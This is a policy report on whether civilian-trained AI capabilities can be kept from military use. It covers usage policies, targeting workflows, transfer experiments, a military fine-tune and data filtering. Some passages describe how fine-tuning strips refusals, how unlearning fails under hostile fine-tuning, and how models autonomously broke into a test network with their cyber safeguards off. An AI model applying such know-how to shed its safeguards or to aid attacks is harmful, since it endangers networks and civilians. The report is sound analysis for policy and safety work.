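# Dual-use defence technology: can civilian-trained capabilities be kept apart from military use?

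## What dual-use technology is and where its use can be restricted

Dual-use technology serves both civilian and military ends. MIT's *Defining "Dual-Use"*, a guide for start-up founders, traces the term to the years after the Second World War, when it referred to nuclear materials that could go into a power station or a bomb. People now apply it to satellite navigation, drones, cloud computing and, above all, general-purpose AI models, which companies train on broad data and customers can use for many tasks. Companies built these models for programmers, office workers and the general public. Armed forces now buy them too, and several suppliers have tried to sell to them while forbidding particular uses, such as mass surveillance or weapons that pick their own targets. The people who have to draft, accept or enforce such a limit need to know whether it can hold while the rest of the product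 stays on sale.

### What counts as dual-use

Export law defines the term by what an item can do. The EU's Regulation 2021/821, in the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines dual-use items as items, software and technology included, "that can be used for both civil and military purposes". The American definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, adds terrorism and weapons of mass destruction to the military side. (The EAR are the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on such exports.)

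Read literally, either definition covers a lorry or a spreadsheet, so the EU regulation lists the items that exporters need permission to export. The list ranges from nuclear materials to computers, navigation and avionics. Items not on the list can also need permission because of their intended use, for instance in chemical weapons or by the military of a country under an arms embargo. An item that is dual-use in the ordinary sense may therefore need no licence. The American rules cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones as well as dual-use items.

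Investors and firms use the term differently. According to MIT's guide, they call a company dual-use if it sells to both government and commercial customers, and the guide argues that founders should treat this as a strategy rather than a product category. A start-up can therefore call itself dual-use because a defence ministry is among its customers, even if no export list mentions its product. The European Investment Fund accepts dual-use investments as long as they exclude weapons and ammunition.

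*How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a Chatham House paper, calls the term "dual-use" "somewhat ill-defined" and places products on a spectrum from civilian to military. Cloud computing sits near the civilian end. Most of its customers are businesses, but it also underpins military AI systems. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military and to weapons manufacturers under a contract called Project Nimbus. Language models, which answer questions and write text or computer code, began as commercial products, and militaries now build them into systems for intelligence analysis, command and targeting. Bego puts AI-enabled drone targeting towards the military end, but notes that it also has a civilian use in monitoring remote oil and gas installations. Satellite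 navigation is hard to place on the spectrum because the same signal guides both delivery vans and bombs.

### From military inventions to commercial purchases

Technology used to move from military to civilian use. The US military paid for GPS, for example, and civilians got it afterwards. Bego describes the same pattern for semiconductors and the internet, both of which grew out of Cold War military contracts.

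AI has mostly moved in the opposite direction, from civilian to military use. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) attributes this to the scale of civilian investment and the pressure on companies to keep releasing better models. The war in Ukraine made the change visible. Ukrainian forces have fought with cheap, disposable drones linked through Starlink, a commercial satellite internet service, and have used computer vision, software that interprets images, to detect Russian troop movements in video footage. Investment in defence start-ups has since grown. Bego cites estimates that those with venture-capital backing in the US and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024.

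The reversal changes who first controls access to a technology. The state decides whether civilians may use what its army commissions, but a company that develops a technology for civilians decides, at least at first, whether the army may have it. The Ploughshares Monitor observes that civilian developers know their work might have military uses but do not design for them, and that no one can predict how such a system will perform in combat.

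The military still shapes the product. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet sued to obtain. In July 2025, four AI companies signed agreements worth up to $200 million each to build prototypes for the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025). The papers provide for "iterative refinement" of the companies' models, in which the military supplies data and briefings and the companies supply engineering advice. A model can start as a civilian product and stay mostly civilian while its developer adapts one version for a military customer.

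### How a general-purpose model is made and delivered

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which are random at the start of training. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, which repeatedly predicts the next fragment, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. After enough repetitions, the weights encode grammar, chemistry, programming and much of what people have written about war, with no separate set of weights for military knowledge.

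The raw model only continues text. To turn it into a product, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. A refusal is a response that declines a request because of this training. The developer or a customer can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data such as maintenance manuals. Fine-tuning can add a skill and can also weaken refusals. Some suppliers offer a government version, a model adapted for national-security customers that usually refuses fewer requests than the public one.

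A supplier's ability to restrict a model's use depends as much on how the model is delivered as on how it is trained. In the usual commercial arrangement, the weights stay in a data centre run by the supplier or its cloud partner, and the customer sends requests over a network. The supplier can surround the model with a safety stack, which is the set of filters, monitors and access controls that check what goes in and comes out. A customer with secrets to protect may want the model on its own closed network, where the supplier sees less or nothing. A smaller model can run on an edge device, a computer on board a drone or vehicle that needs no connection. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can download and run such an open-weight model.

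Another firm often stands between the developer and the soldier. Lockheed Martin, a weapons manufacturer, has offered Meta's open-weight model Llama to its defence clients, according to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*. The data company Scale AI has adapted the same model for national-security work. A prime contractor is a firm that holds the main government contract and builds other firms' products into its own.

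### Where a restriction can act

A use restriction is any limit a supplier sets on what a customer may do with a product, whether through contract, design or access control. Governments can add their own limits. Together, suppliers and governments can act at seven points, from the development of the model to the laws that apply to it.

| Point | Who acts | What the restriction consists of |
|---|---|---|
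| Training data | Developer | Leaving out material, such as texts on weapons design, so that the model learns less of it |
| Model behaviour | Developer | Training the model to refuse certain requests |
| Contract | Supplier and customer | A standard usage policy (the supplier's list of permitted and forbidden uses) or negotiated clauses |
| Deployment | Whoever runs the model | Choosing where it runs, approving users, filtering and monitoring requests |
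| Resale or release | Supplier, resellers, export authorities | Deciding who may pass the product on, and whether to publish the weights |
| Withdrawal | Supplier | Suspending an account or ending the contract |
| Law | Legislatures, agencies, courts | Binding the user or the supplier, whatever the contract permits |

Only limits on training data and model behaviour change what the model itself will do, but they are imprecise. The Ploughshares Monitor describes an AI model for discovering drugs that, in six hours, suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons, some of them extremely toxic nerve agents. The chemistry that made the model useful in medicine also made that output possible, so a developer would struggle to remove the dangerous capability and keep the useful one. A contract can be precise enough to forbid a single task, but it leaves the model's capability unchanged and depends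 on the customer keeping its word or on somebody checking.

How an AI model is delivered determines where its use can still be restricted after the sale. A supplier that keeps the model's weights in its own cloud can filter requests, monitor use and withdraw access. A developer that publishes the weights loses these controls and has to rely on whatever refusals remain after others fine-tune the model, a licence whose breaches it will rarely see, and the law.

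OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, combined several of these points in its deployment on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud and not on edge devices, OpenAI operates its own safety stack, staff with security clearance stay involved, the contract names forbidden uses, and the company can terminate it if the government breaks the terms. OpenAI contrasts this with other laboratories that, it says, relied mainly on usage policies. Outsiders cannot check much of this. The Intercept obtained an amended contract from the same week, in which the government had blacked out the entire section headed "System Oversight".

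### The kinds of military use

"Military use" covers both a spell-checker at headquarters and a drone that kills autonomously. The 2025 Pentagon agreements grouped "warfighting", automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence in one project, and public debate also tends to group them together. It helps to consider these uses separately when drafting a limit, starting with those furthest from the use of force.

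Office work means drafting, summarising and programming. TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* reports that Lockheed Martin used Llama to speed up code generation, data analysis and business processes. A bank might use it for the same tasks. Logistics means moving, supplying and repairing. The software company Oracle used Llama to compile aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. No one doing this work asks the model about targets, although the aircraft may well be used to drop bombs.

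Intelligence analysis turns large amounts of material into findings about people, places and intentions. Examples include tracing terrorists' finances and Ukraine's search of drone footage. This category is awkward for suppliers because the same finding can end up in a diplomat's briefing or on a list of targets. Cyber operations are similarly ambiguous because they include both defending one's own networks and breaking into an enemy's, and both involve finding flaws in software.

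A decision-support system sorts information or proposes options, including targets, for a human who makes the decision. Of the publicly known uses of general-purpose models, this is the closest to killing. The Intercept cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used models from the AI company Anthropic in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification".

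An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's rule, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post critical of the Pentagon's position, objects that the directive never defines "appropriate". OpenAI argues that its cloud-only deployment rules out autonomous weapons, since they would need a model on board. That may be true of the weapon itself, but cloud-only deployment does not prevent a model in a data centre from helping to draw up the target list beforehand.

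A ban on all military use would therefore stop the maintenance manuals, and a ban on weapons alone might let the target list through.

### What the companies have forbidden

Over the past few years, the large AI companies have moved from broad bans towards bans on specific uses, usually reserving the right to make exceptions for governments.

Google adopted its ban first, in 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The company published principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. OpenAI's usage policy ruled out "military and warfare" use until 10 January 2024, when the company rewrote the policy without those words. In the changelog to *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI describes the revision only as an effort to be clearer and to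 give more service-specific guidance.

In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama model to US national-security agencies and their contractors. For everyone else, it kept its policy prohibiting use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI in weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry* compared the old and new principles and found that this line had been removed. In *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the new principles, Google argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, nearly as pervasive as mobile phones, and that democracies should lead in the global competition over it.

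The policies in force at the end of 2026 differ considerably. OpenAI's usage policy, effective from 20 November, forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use", including for conventional weapons, and any national-security or intelligence purpose that the company has not reviewed and approved, but it allows case-by-case exceptions for particular partners. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, a separate document from July 2026, governs what approved government customers may do. The company refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. It declines to draw a line between offence and defence, and says that targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed" but call for closer scrutiny.

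These principles require people to make informed decisions about the conditions of a system's deployment, including the type of target and the limits of time and area, but not to judge every action it takes. A weapon that chose its own targets within those limits might meet this requirement. Yet OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published with the principles, repeats that no one may use the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons, and calls the two positions consistent. It is safer to hold the company to the narrower statement.

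Anthropic's public text is the most detailed. Its *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, dates to 12 November 2026, excludes no industry as such. It forbids customers to develop or design weapons, write software for targeting or fire control, or put weapons on drones. It also lists "battlefield management" under surveillance, next to facial recognition and predictive policing, as a way of tracking people without their consent. The company may agree different limits with a government customer if it judges the contract and the safeguards adequate. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a support page on such contracts, gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example and keeps the bans on weapons and domestic surveillance.

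Google now promises the least, as its *AI Principles* list no forbidden applications and commit it only to oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". ConductAtlas found that wording still in place on 24 September 2026. The company's product rules, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), do not mention weapons or the military. They do forbid facilitating violence and tracking people without their consent, though Google may allow exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. In the February 2025 post, Google also says it will consider whether work needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on widely available general-purpose technology. It does not say which of these it favours, but it treats building something for an army as different from selling the army what everyone else can buy.

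## Judging whether the military capability is distinct from the civilian one

Google distinguishes between building something for an army and selling it what everyone else can buy. This distinction helps only if somebody can work out how much of a military task needs anything special. Suppliers and buyers both get this wrong. A supplier may promise to withhold a military capability that its ordinary product already has, and a ministry may pay for "military AI" that is an office product loaded with new documents. They tend to judge the product as a whole, although most military tasks consist of smaller jobs, many of which civilians also do.

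A better test is to take those jobs one at a time and break each into steps. The first question for each step is whether it needs a skill that civilian training does not supply. Data, equipment and access to secret networks do not count as skills here, because the customer can often add them without the supplier's help. The second question is whether an outsider could tell the military use of the step from a civilian one. The answer depends on who the outsider is. The supplier may be able to read the requests and a regulator may be able to read the contract, but a foreign government may have little more than satellite pictures of a data centre.

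The answers help determine which kind of limit is worth attempting. If a military step needs a skill that civilian work doesn't, the supplier can decline to build that skill. If both need the same skill but the military use is recognisable, someone can forbid that use and check for it. If the military use also looks like civilian use, any limit depends on the customer's honesty, however carefully it is worded.

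### A targeting process taken apart

Suppose an air force wants software that helps it find and attack enemy commanders. The table splits the work into six steps. Its entries are judgements based on how the techniques work and who else uses them, so another assessor might judge one or two differently.

| Step | A civilian equivalent | What the armed force adds | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
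| Collect images | Crop surveys, mapping, commercial satellite pictures | Its own sensors, and aircraft that can survive over enemy territory | Often, from the aircraft, but not from an order for commercial pictures |
| Detect objects | Counting cars, ships or damaged roofs | Labelled pictures of launchers, decoys and camouflage | Only from the labels or the training pictures |
| Identify people | Unlocking a phone, tagging friends in photographs | A watch list, and practice on poor, distant images | Only from the watch list |
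| Merge reports | Company research, fraud investigation, journalism | Access to secret reports | Hardly, without reading the reports |
| Rank targets | Scoring insurance claims or sales leads | Criteria such as military value, legal status and expected civilian deaths | Only from the criteria |
| Choose a weapon | Assigning vehicles to jobs, a loose parallel | Data on blast, accuracy and fuses, and a link to the units that fire | Yes, from almost any request |

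Civilian products already do something close to the first five steps. Ranking is the most uncomfortable of them. An insurer's software scores each claim by applying a set of criteria to the evidence, then sorts the results. The program would run the same way if someone replaced "likely fraud" with "military value". Ranking targets well requires judging whether a person is a lawful target and who else is in the building, which nobody learns from insurance claims. But a model that lacks this judgement will still produce a list that looks much like a good one.

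Choosing the weapon comes closest to being a separate military skill. It depends on measurements that armed forces make on test ranges and mostly do not share, so a civilian developer can leave the subject out without damaging its product. But before that step, the software has already found the commander and moved the name up the list, so a supplier that withholds only weapon choice is still supplying software that helps find and rank targets.

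### Why civilian training carries over

Engineers call it transfer when a model reuses what it learned on one kind of material to work on another. An image model processes a picture in layers. The early layers respond to edges and changes of colour, and later ones combine these into textures, corners, wheels or windows. A lorry has a different outline when seen from orbit than from the pavement, but both pictures consist of edges, shadows and repeated patterns, and the early layers respond to those wherever they occur.

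To reuse such a model, an engineer feeds it new pictures and records the list of numbers, called features, that it computes for each one. The engineer then trains a small classifier on the features, using perhaps a few hundred labelled examples instead of millions. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If a linear probe does well, the model's original training had already separated the categories, and the engineer only had to label them.

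To predict the next words of repair manuals, court judgments and railway timetables, a model must similarly keep track of who does what, in which order and in what quantity. Working with a military operations order requires the same ability. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that military strategy draws on strategic awareness and long-term planning, which companies also want from a model, together with knowledge of the military field. Of these, only knowledge of the military field is specific to military use.

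Transfer from civilian to military use has limits, and overhead images are likely to be a hard case. They have no fixed "up", a vehicle may occupy only a few pixels, and some sensors record infrared or radar, which ordinary cameras do not.

### Experiments on overhead images

Many developers have assumed that a model for satellite work should be trained on satellite images. *Rethinking Electro-Optical Vision Foundation Models for Remote Sensing Retrieval* (2026) notes that most studies compared these specialised models with one another and paid little attention to how well strong general models would perform.

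*Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?* (2025) made that comparison with the training method held constant. One version of the image model iBOT had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with little or no satellite imagery. A second was trained on MillionAID, a similarly sized collection of overhead images. Both were fine-tuned, then tested on images blurrier than those used for fine-tuning, which matters because most freely available satellite imagery is coarse. Pretraining on overhead images brought no consistent benefit. The paper adds that general models keep getting stronger, which makes it harder for specialised ones to compete.

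A year later, Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026), of the Indian satellite-analytics firm SatSure, reported more mixed results in *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*. They compared satellite-trained models with matched general ones on scene classification, which means sorting images by what the land contains. They gave each model few labelled examples and repeated the test on six random selections of them. On most datasets and measures, satellite pretraining significantly helped in three pairs and significantly hurt in two. In one of those two, the satellite version of a model called DINOv3 scored up to 22.5 points lower than the general version on a linear probe. Two other models had been trained on the same satellite images by related methods, but satellite pretraining helped one and hurt the other. Knowing that a model was trained on satellite imagery therefore tells a buyer little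 about how well it will perform.

Both models in each of these comparisons had some pretraining, so measuring what pretraining of any kind contributes requires a model with none. *geo-eval-harness* (2026), a common testing system for such models, includes two baselines without pretraining alongside 45 models pretrained on Earth-observation data and 53 pretrained on natural images. It drops two of its original tests, one on solar panels and one on brick kilns, because most models scored above 95% and the results no longer distinguished between them, so the choice of pretraining hardly matters for some objects.

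None of these experiments involved camouflaged launchers or enemy decoys, which are harder to identify than unconcealed targets such as farmland and brick kilns. The satellite-trained models were also largely products of civilian research. The results support only the limited conclusion that an armed force can often start with a general model to interpret overhead images, though how much more development it needs depends on the target.

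### A military fine-tune of a public model

For text, the most detailed public experiment comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells models for military computers with no network connection. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records that language models wrote from military documents and websites. One model summarised each document, another turned passages into questions and answers, and a third accepted, repaired or rejected each pair.

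The team then compared the resulting model with GPT-5, at the time one of the strongest models available through the cloud. They tested both models on four sets of military questions at three levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much a model reasons before it answers. Another model graded the answers. The company keeps the questions and the absolute scores secret on national-security grounds, so it published only relative error.

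| Test | Questions | EdgeRunner's error against GPT-5's, both at medium effort | Result at low, medium and high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mostly infantry | 180 | 27% lower | Tie, tie, win |
| Combat medic | 446 | 32% higher | Tie, tie, loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% higher | Tie, tie, tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% lower | Loss, win, win |

The paper's title claims "military task parity". A tie here means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and with 142 questions, even a 39% higher error rate counts as a tie. The large general-knowledge test gives firmer evidence. On that test, the small model was slightly better at two settings and worse at one.

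GPT-5's performance matters at least as much as EdgeRunner's for judging separability. EdgeRunner had not fine-tuned GPT-5 for military use, yet its own specialist model struggled to beat GPT-5 on questions about infantry work and battlefield medicine. The paper's military results also leave out the untuned gpt-oss-20b, so they don't show how much the 1.6 million records added. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend five to ten passes over the data, but on the 5,000-question test, otherwise similar runs with one and eight passes differed by less than two points of relative error. The model may have learned quickly, or it may already have known much of the material.

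The fine-tuned model also kept its civilian abilities. In 18 comparisons with the original on science, mathematics, instruction-following and similar tests, it did significantly worse only once, on school mathematics at low effort. An inspector using ordinary civilian tests would therefore find almost no sign that it was a military version. However, the military tests all required written answers drawn from official doctrine, so they did not measure whether the model could perform practical tasks such as aiming a mortar.

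### What a share of training does and does not measure

People who argue that military AI is really civilian AI often point to how little of the training is military. The arithmetic is simple. Engineers estimate training compute, the total number of calculations, as about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word.) For one model the six and the number of weights are the same in both phases, so they cancel:

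fine-tuning compute ÷ pretraining compute ≈ fine-tuning tokens ÷ pretraining tokens

If a model is trained on 15 trillion tokens and then on 1 billion tokens of military text, the added text equals about 0.007% of the original amount.

EdgeRunner's published settings give a rough upper limit on the number of training tokens in a real case. The training program handled text in stretches of 4,096 tokens. If each of the 1.6 million records had filled a whole stretch, one pass would have used about 6.6 billion tokens and the ten passes of the final run 66 billion, or 0.4% of the same illustrative 15 trillion. Questions with answers are usually far shorter, so the true figure is probably much lower. The team made more than 40 full training runs, most of them with a single pass, and 40 such passes would total less than 2% even at the upper limit. These figures leave out the cost of generating the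 records and the wages of the people who checked the tests.

However, the share of compute spent on military training does not measure how much that training contributes to the capability. Suppose that a civilian model recognises 60 of 100 vehicles in a military test, and 85 after fine-tuning on a small military dataset. The same kind of model, trained from scratch on the military dataset alone, recognises 5. The military data adds 25 vehicles to what the civilian model recognises and yields 5 when used alone. No percentage split is correct, because most of the gain appears only when the two kinds of training are combined. If the target were instead a radar that no public photograph shows, the civilian model might score zero and the fine-tuned one 80. A few thousandths of one per cent of the compute would then make a useless system useful.

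A small amount of training can also make a model worse. One of EdgeRunner's trial runs used a learning rate ten times higher, smaller batches and machine-written reasoning examples, and its error on the combat-arms questions was more than six times that of the final model. Fine-tuning takes little computing time, but it requires someone who knows how to do it.

A buyer or regulator who wants to know what the military training contributed should therefore ask for test scores rather than compute figures. The scores should cover the civilian model, the fine-tuned model and, if there is money to train one, a model with military training only, all tested on the customer's own task.

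### Research on watching people

The step in the targeting table that identifies people draws on a large body of civilian work. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues traced how such work is used. They analysed more than 19,000 computer-vision papers and more than 23,000 patents, according to *Big Brother IS watching you!*, Scimex's summary for journalists. In the sample they read by hand, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents concerned data about people. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, reports a fivefold rise in the number of papers linked to later surveillance patents, in material spanning four decades.

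These figures cover surveillance in general, much of it commercial. The field also grew enormously over those decades, so a fivefold rise in numbers need not mean a rising share. 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, which covered an earlier version of the research in 2023, reports that the researchers identified surveillance patents with a list of words, which will catch some patents that mention surveillance only in passing. A patent can also cite a paper that its inventors did not need. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower definition in a study of papers from 2015 to 2019. It defined visual surveillance research as work on algorithms, such as facial recognition, that could be used to watch individuals or groups. CSET cautions that only a small part of computer vision may bear on any one concern, and that many uses,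 such as tagging friends in photographs, are harmless.

Birhane and colleagues found that researchers often write "object" when they mean a person, so a paper on "object detection" may describe a system for following pedestrians. If a product sheet uses the same vocabulary, a reader can't tell from it whether the customer is tracking parcels or people. Anyone drafting or checking a limit on surveillance should ask what the objects are.

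### Breaking into a network

Military capability is least distinct from civilian capability in cyber operations. Security firms break into their clients' networks every day, with the clients' consent, to find weaknesses before criminals do. They map the network, look for a flaw, write code to exploit it and move from one machine to the next. A military attacker follows the same steps, but without permission.

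The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on general-purpose models' attempts to break into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted weakness. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

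The conditions favoured the attacker more than those on a real military network, which would have defenders. The institute had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so members of the public would not get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

Even so, the models already had the skill before the safeguards were switched off, and the safeguards kept ordinary customers from using it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, about an earlier round of testing, reports the institute's explanation that skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in programming and in working without supervision. Outsiders cannot fully confirm this because they do not know exactly what OpenAI trained the models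 on. If it is right, a company that improves its programming assistant for banks and software firms also improves it for a cyber command, whether or not it has a military customer. Developers cannot simply choose not to add such skills, and their attempts to remove them have had mixed success.

### Whether an outsider could tell

Arms-control scholars have thought hardest about telling civilian and military uses apart, because states that sign a treaty want to know whether the other side is cheating. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote his paper, builds on two variables that the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe set out in 2023. Distinguishability is how easily other states can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. Integration is how widely and deeply both the armed forces and the civilian economy have adopted the technology.

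Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. If the technology is also highly integrated into the armed forces, a close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty. Civilian uranium enrichment is hard to distinguish from military enrichment, since the same plant can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. But such plants are separate from the rest of the armed forces, and governments have been willing to let inspectors in. Warships are highly integrated because navies use them for many purposes, but their guns and armour distinguish them from merchant ships, so intelligence services can count them from a distance.

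Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and highly integrated are the most difficult to monitor. Satellites were an example in the late 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and neither side wanted the other to examine its spacecraft closely. General-purpose AI models make this problem worse. To establish what a defence ministry does with one, an inspector would have to read the ministry's requests, which might include both payroll questions and war plans.

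Hickey considers four factors in asking where in a model's life civilian and military uses become distinguishable. Among inputs, he rates algorithms very low for distinguishability, data low, and computing power low to medium, since the same chips can simulate the climate or a military campaign. For capabilities, he argues that the difference shrinks as a model becomes more general, learns more about sensitive fields or has abilities that outsiders cannot predict. The uses are easier to distinguish in system use cases, his term for what people build around the model and do with it. He rates software medium and hardware high, because a missile launcher is visibly different from a laptop. He rates the information environment medium, since models make it easier both to fabricate evidence and to sift it. The fourth factor is deployment, where the uses are easier to tell apart if soldiers and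 civilians run different, specialised systems, and harder if civilian improvements spill over into military ones.

Hickey expresses that spillover as a ratio, dividing the percentage gain in military performance by the percentage gain in civilian performance that caused it. A 20% civilian gain that brings a 5% military gain gives 0.25. There is no agreed scale for measuring either kind of performance, so the ratio is more useful as a way of thinking than as a statistic. Hickey judged it to be low in July 2024, when armed forces had barely begun to use these models. That judgement is now dated, because US Central Command has since reportedly used such models in targeting, and the Zero Energy result suggests a ratio much closer to one for cyberattack.

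He observes that fine-tuning data is better evidence of a customer's purpose than pretraining data, because it is smaller and more specific. A regulator or a supplier with a right to see documents can use this, since a set of labelled images of missile launchers is hard to justify as civilian. But the customer may not need to fine-tune at all, which would leave no such data to inspect.

Hickey is writing about rival states. A supplier that hosts its own model is better placed than they are, because it may notice a question about fuses. But if the model runs on a closed military network, the supplier may know little more than a foreign government does.

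### What stays military

The counterargument starts from the fact that a model is a small part of a weapon. Hickey himself lists the steps needed to convert a civilian capability into a military one: researching the particular application, combining the capability with military hardware, testing it under military conditions and making it compatible with an armed force's existing systems. A longer conversion gives others more time to notice it.

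His example is Aegis, the US Navy's missile-defence system, whose software handles short- and medium-range missiles. A general model might well learn to predict the path of a longer-range missile, but the interceptors still could not reach it, and someone would have to redesign, build and test new ones. Drones can carry only so much weight, which limits their onboard computers, and they cannot always wait for an answer from a distant data centre. Hickey notes that military drones mostly run different models from those of the big AI companies, and that armed forces tend to prefer durable, older chips to the fastest ones.

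Military data is also scarce, partly because enemies deliberately hide equipment such as launchers, so few pictures of it are available. Expert judgement is expensive too. FitzGerald and colleagues had three army officers, with more than 45 years' experience between them, check most of their test questions. They describe tests that experts write from scratch as substantially more expensive, and only one of their four tests was written that way. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that users must validate each satellite model on the data they intend to use it for. A drop of 22.5 points that is a nuisance in a survey of farmland would get people killed in a system that distinguishes soldiers from farmers.

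This argument is strong for the parts of war that involve physical objects, such as flying over defended territory or guiding a missile. It also applies to small states and armed groups, which can download a model but have no satellites or test ranges. It is much weaker for merging reports, ranking names or breaking into a network, where the work happens on ordinary computers.

Scarcity also matters less with the Pentagon, the customer that suppliers argue with most, because it owns the sensors, the secret data and the ranges. It sometimes lacks the engineering skill to integrate them. A supplier can withhold that skill, since it knows when its own staff are labelling launchers or connecting a model to a fire-control system. In that respect, Google's distinction rests on something a company can observe. But the Pentagon can then ask a prime contractor to do the same work with the standard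 product.

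## Building separate civilian and military versions

A supplier has to change the product itself to stop a prime contractor from doing military work with the standard version. It can keep the unwanted capability out of the civilian model, or train that model to refuse military requests and sell armed forces a version that refuses fewer of them. Armed forces could also have their own systems, trained separately from commercial ones. Drones mostly run separate models already, but separate military training for large language models is still mainly a proposal.

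| Approach | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the capability from the civilian model | Little computing, some harmless text, and a decision before training starts | Users supply the missing facts themselves, and general skills survive |
| Refusals in the public model, fewer in a government version | A second model to adapt and test in every generation | Legitimate civilian users meet refusals, and the government version has the capability without the barrier |
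| Train military systems separately | Repeating most of the civilian training | The military model falls behind, or learns from the same public text as the commercial one |

### Filtering and unlearning

Filtering removes the relevant text from the training data, so the model never learns from it. Unlearning starts with a finished model and trains it to perform badly on chosen material, so a company could train one model and make a reduced copy for the public. This looks more convenient than filtering, but the reduced copy usually still contains the knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude from earlier research that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. They write that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one round of adjustments to the model's weights.

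In *Deep Ignorance*, one of the most detailed public tests of filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and tried to keep them from learning facts that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used a public test on virology and laboratory methods as a harmless stand-in for those facts.

A program first checked every document against a list of terms such as "pathogen". It passed the documents with fewer than two matches, about 92% of the total. In the strictest version, the team discarded all the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase of training and cleared nearly half of them. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that went into training. The strict version probably discarded a lot of harmless text. A filter for military material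 would have a similar problem, since words such as "mortar", "shell", "magazine" and "mine" also have civilian meanings.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that required them to judge each possible answer separately, and they showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering lowered scores less than circuit breaking, a leading unlearning method. However, models can easily score well on such questions without the knowledge being tested. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, so the team set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Buyers who want proof that a model lacks some knowledge should ask how the tester handled these shortcuts.

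The team then tried to teach the models the missing biology. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models protected after training. Circuit breaking, one of those later protections, quickly lost its effect even when the team fine-tuned the models on unrelated text, so a customer could undo it by accident.

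O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 training steps as very many, since anyone able to run 100 could easily run a few thousand more. They think obtaining good text to train on would be harder. The biology test is part of a set that also covers chemistry and cybersecurity, and its makers reported spending more than $200,000 on the whole set. From this, O'Brien's team infers that suitable text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. That expense might stop a small group with a downloaded model, but an air force already has manuals and test results it could train on.

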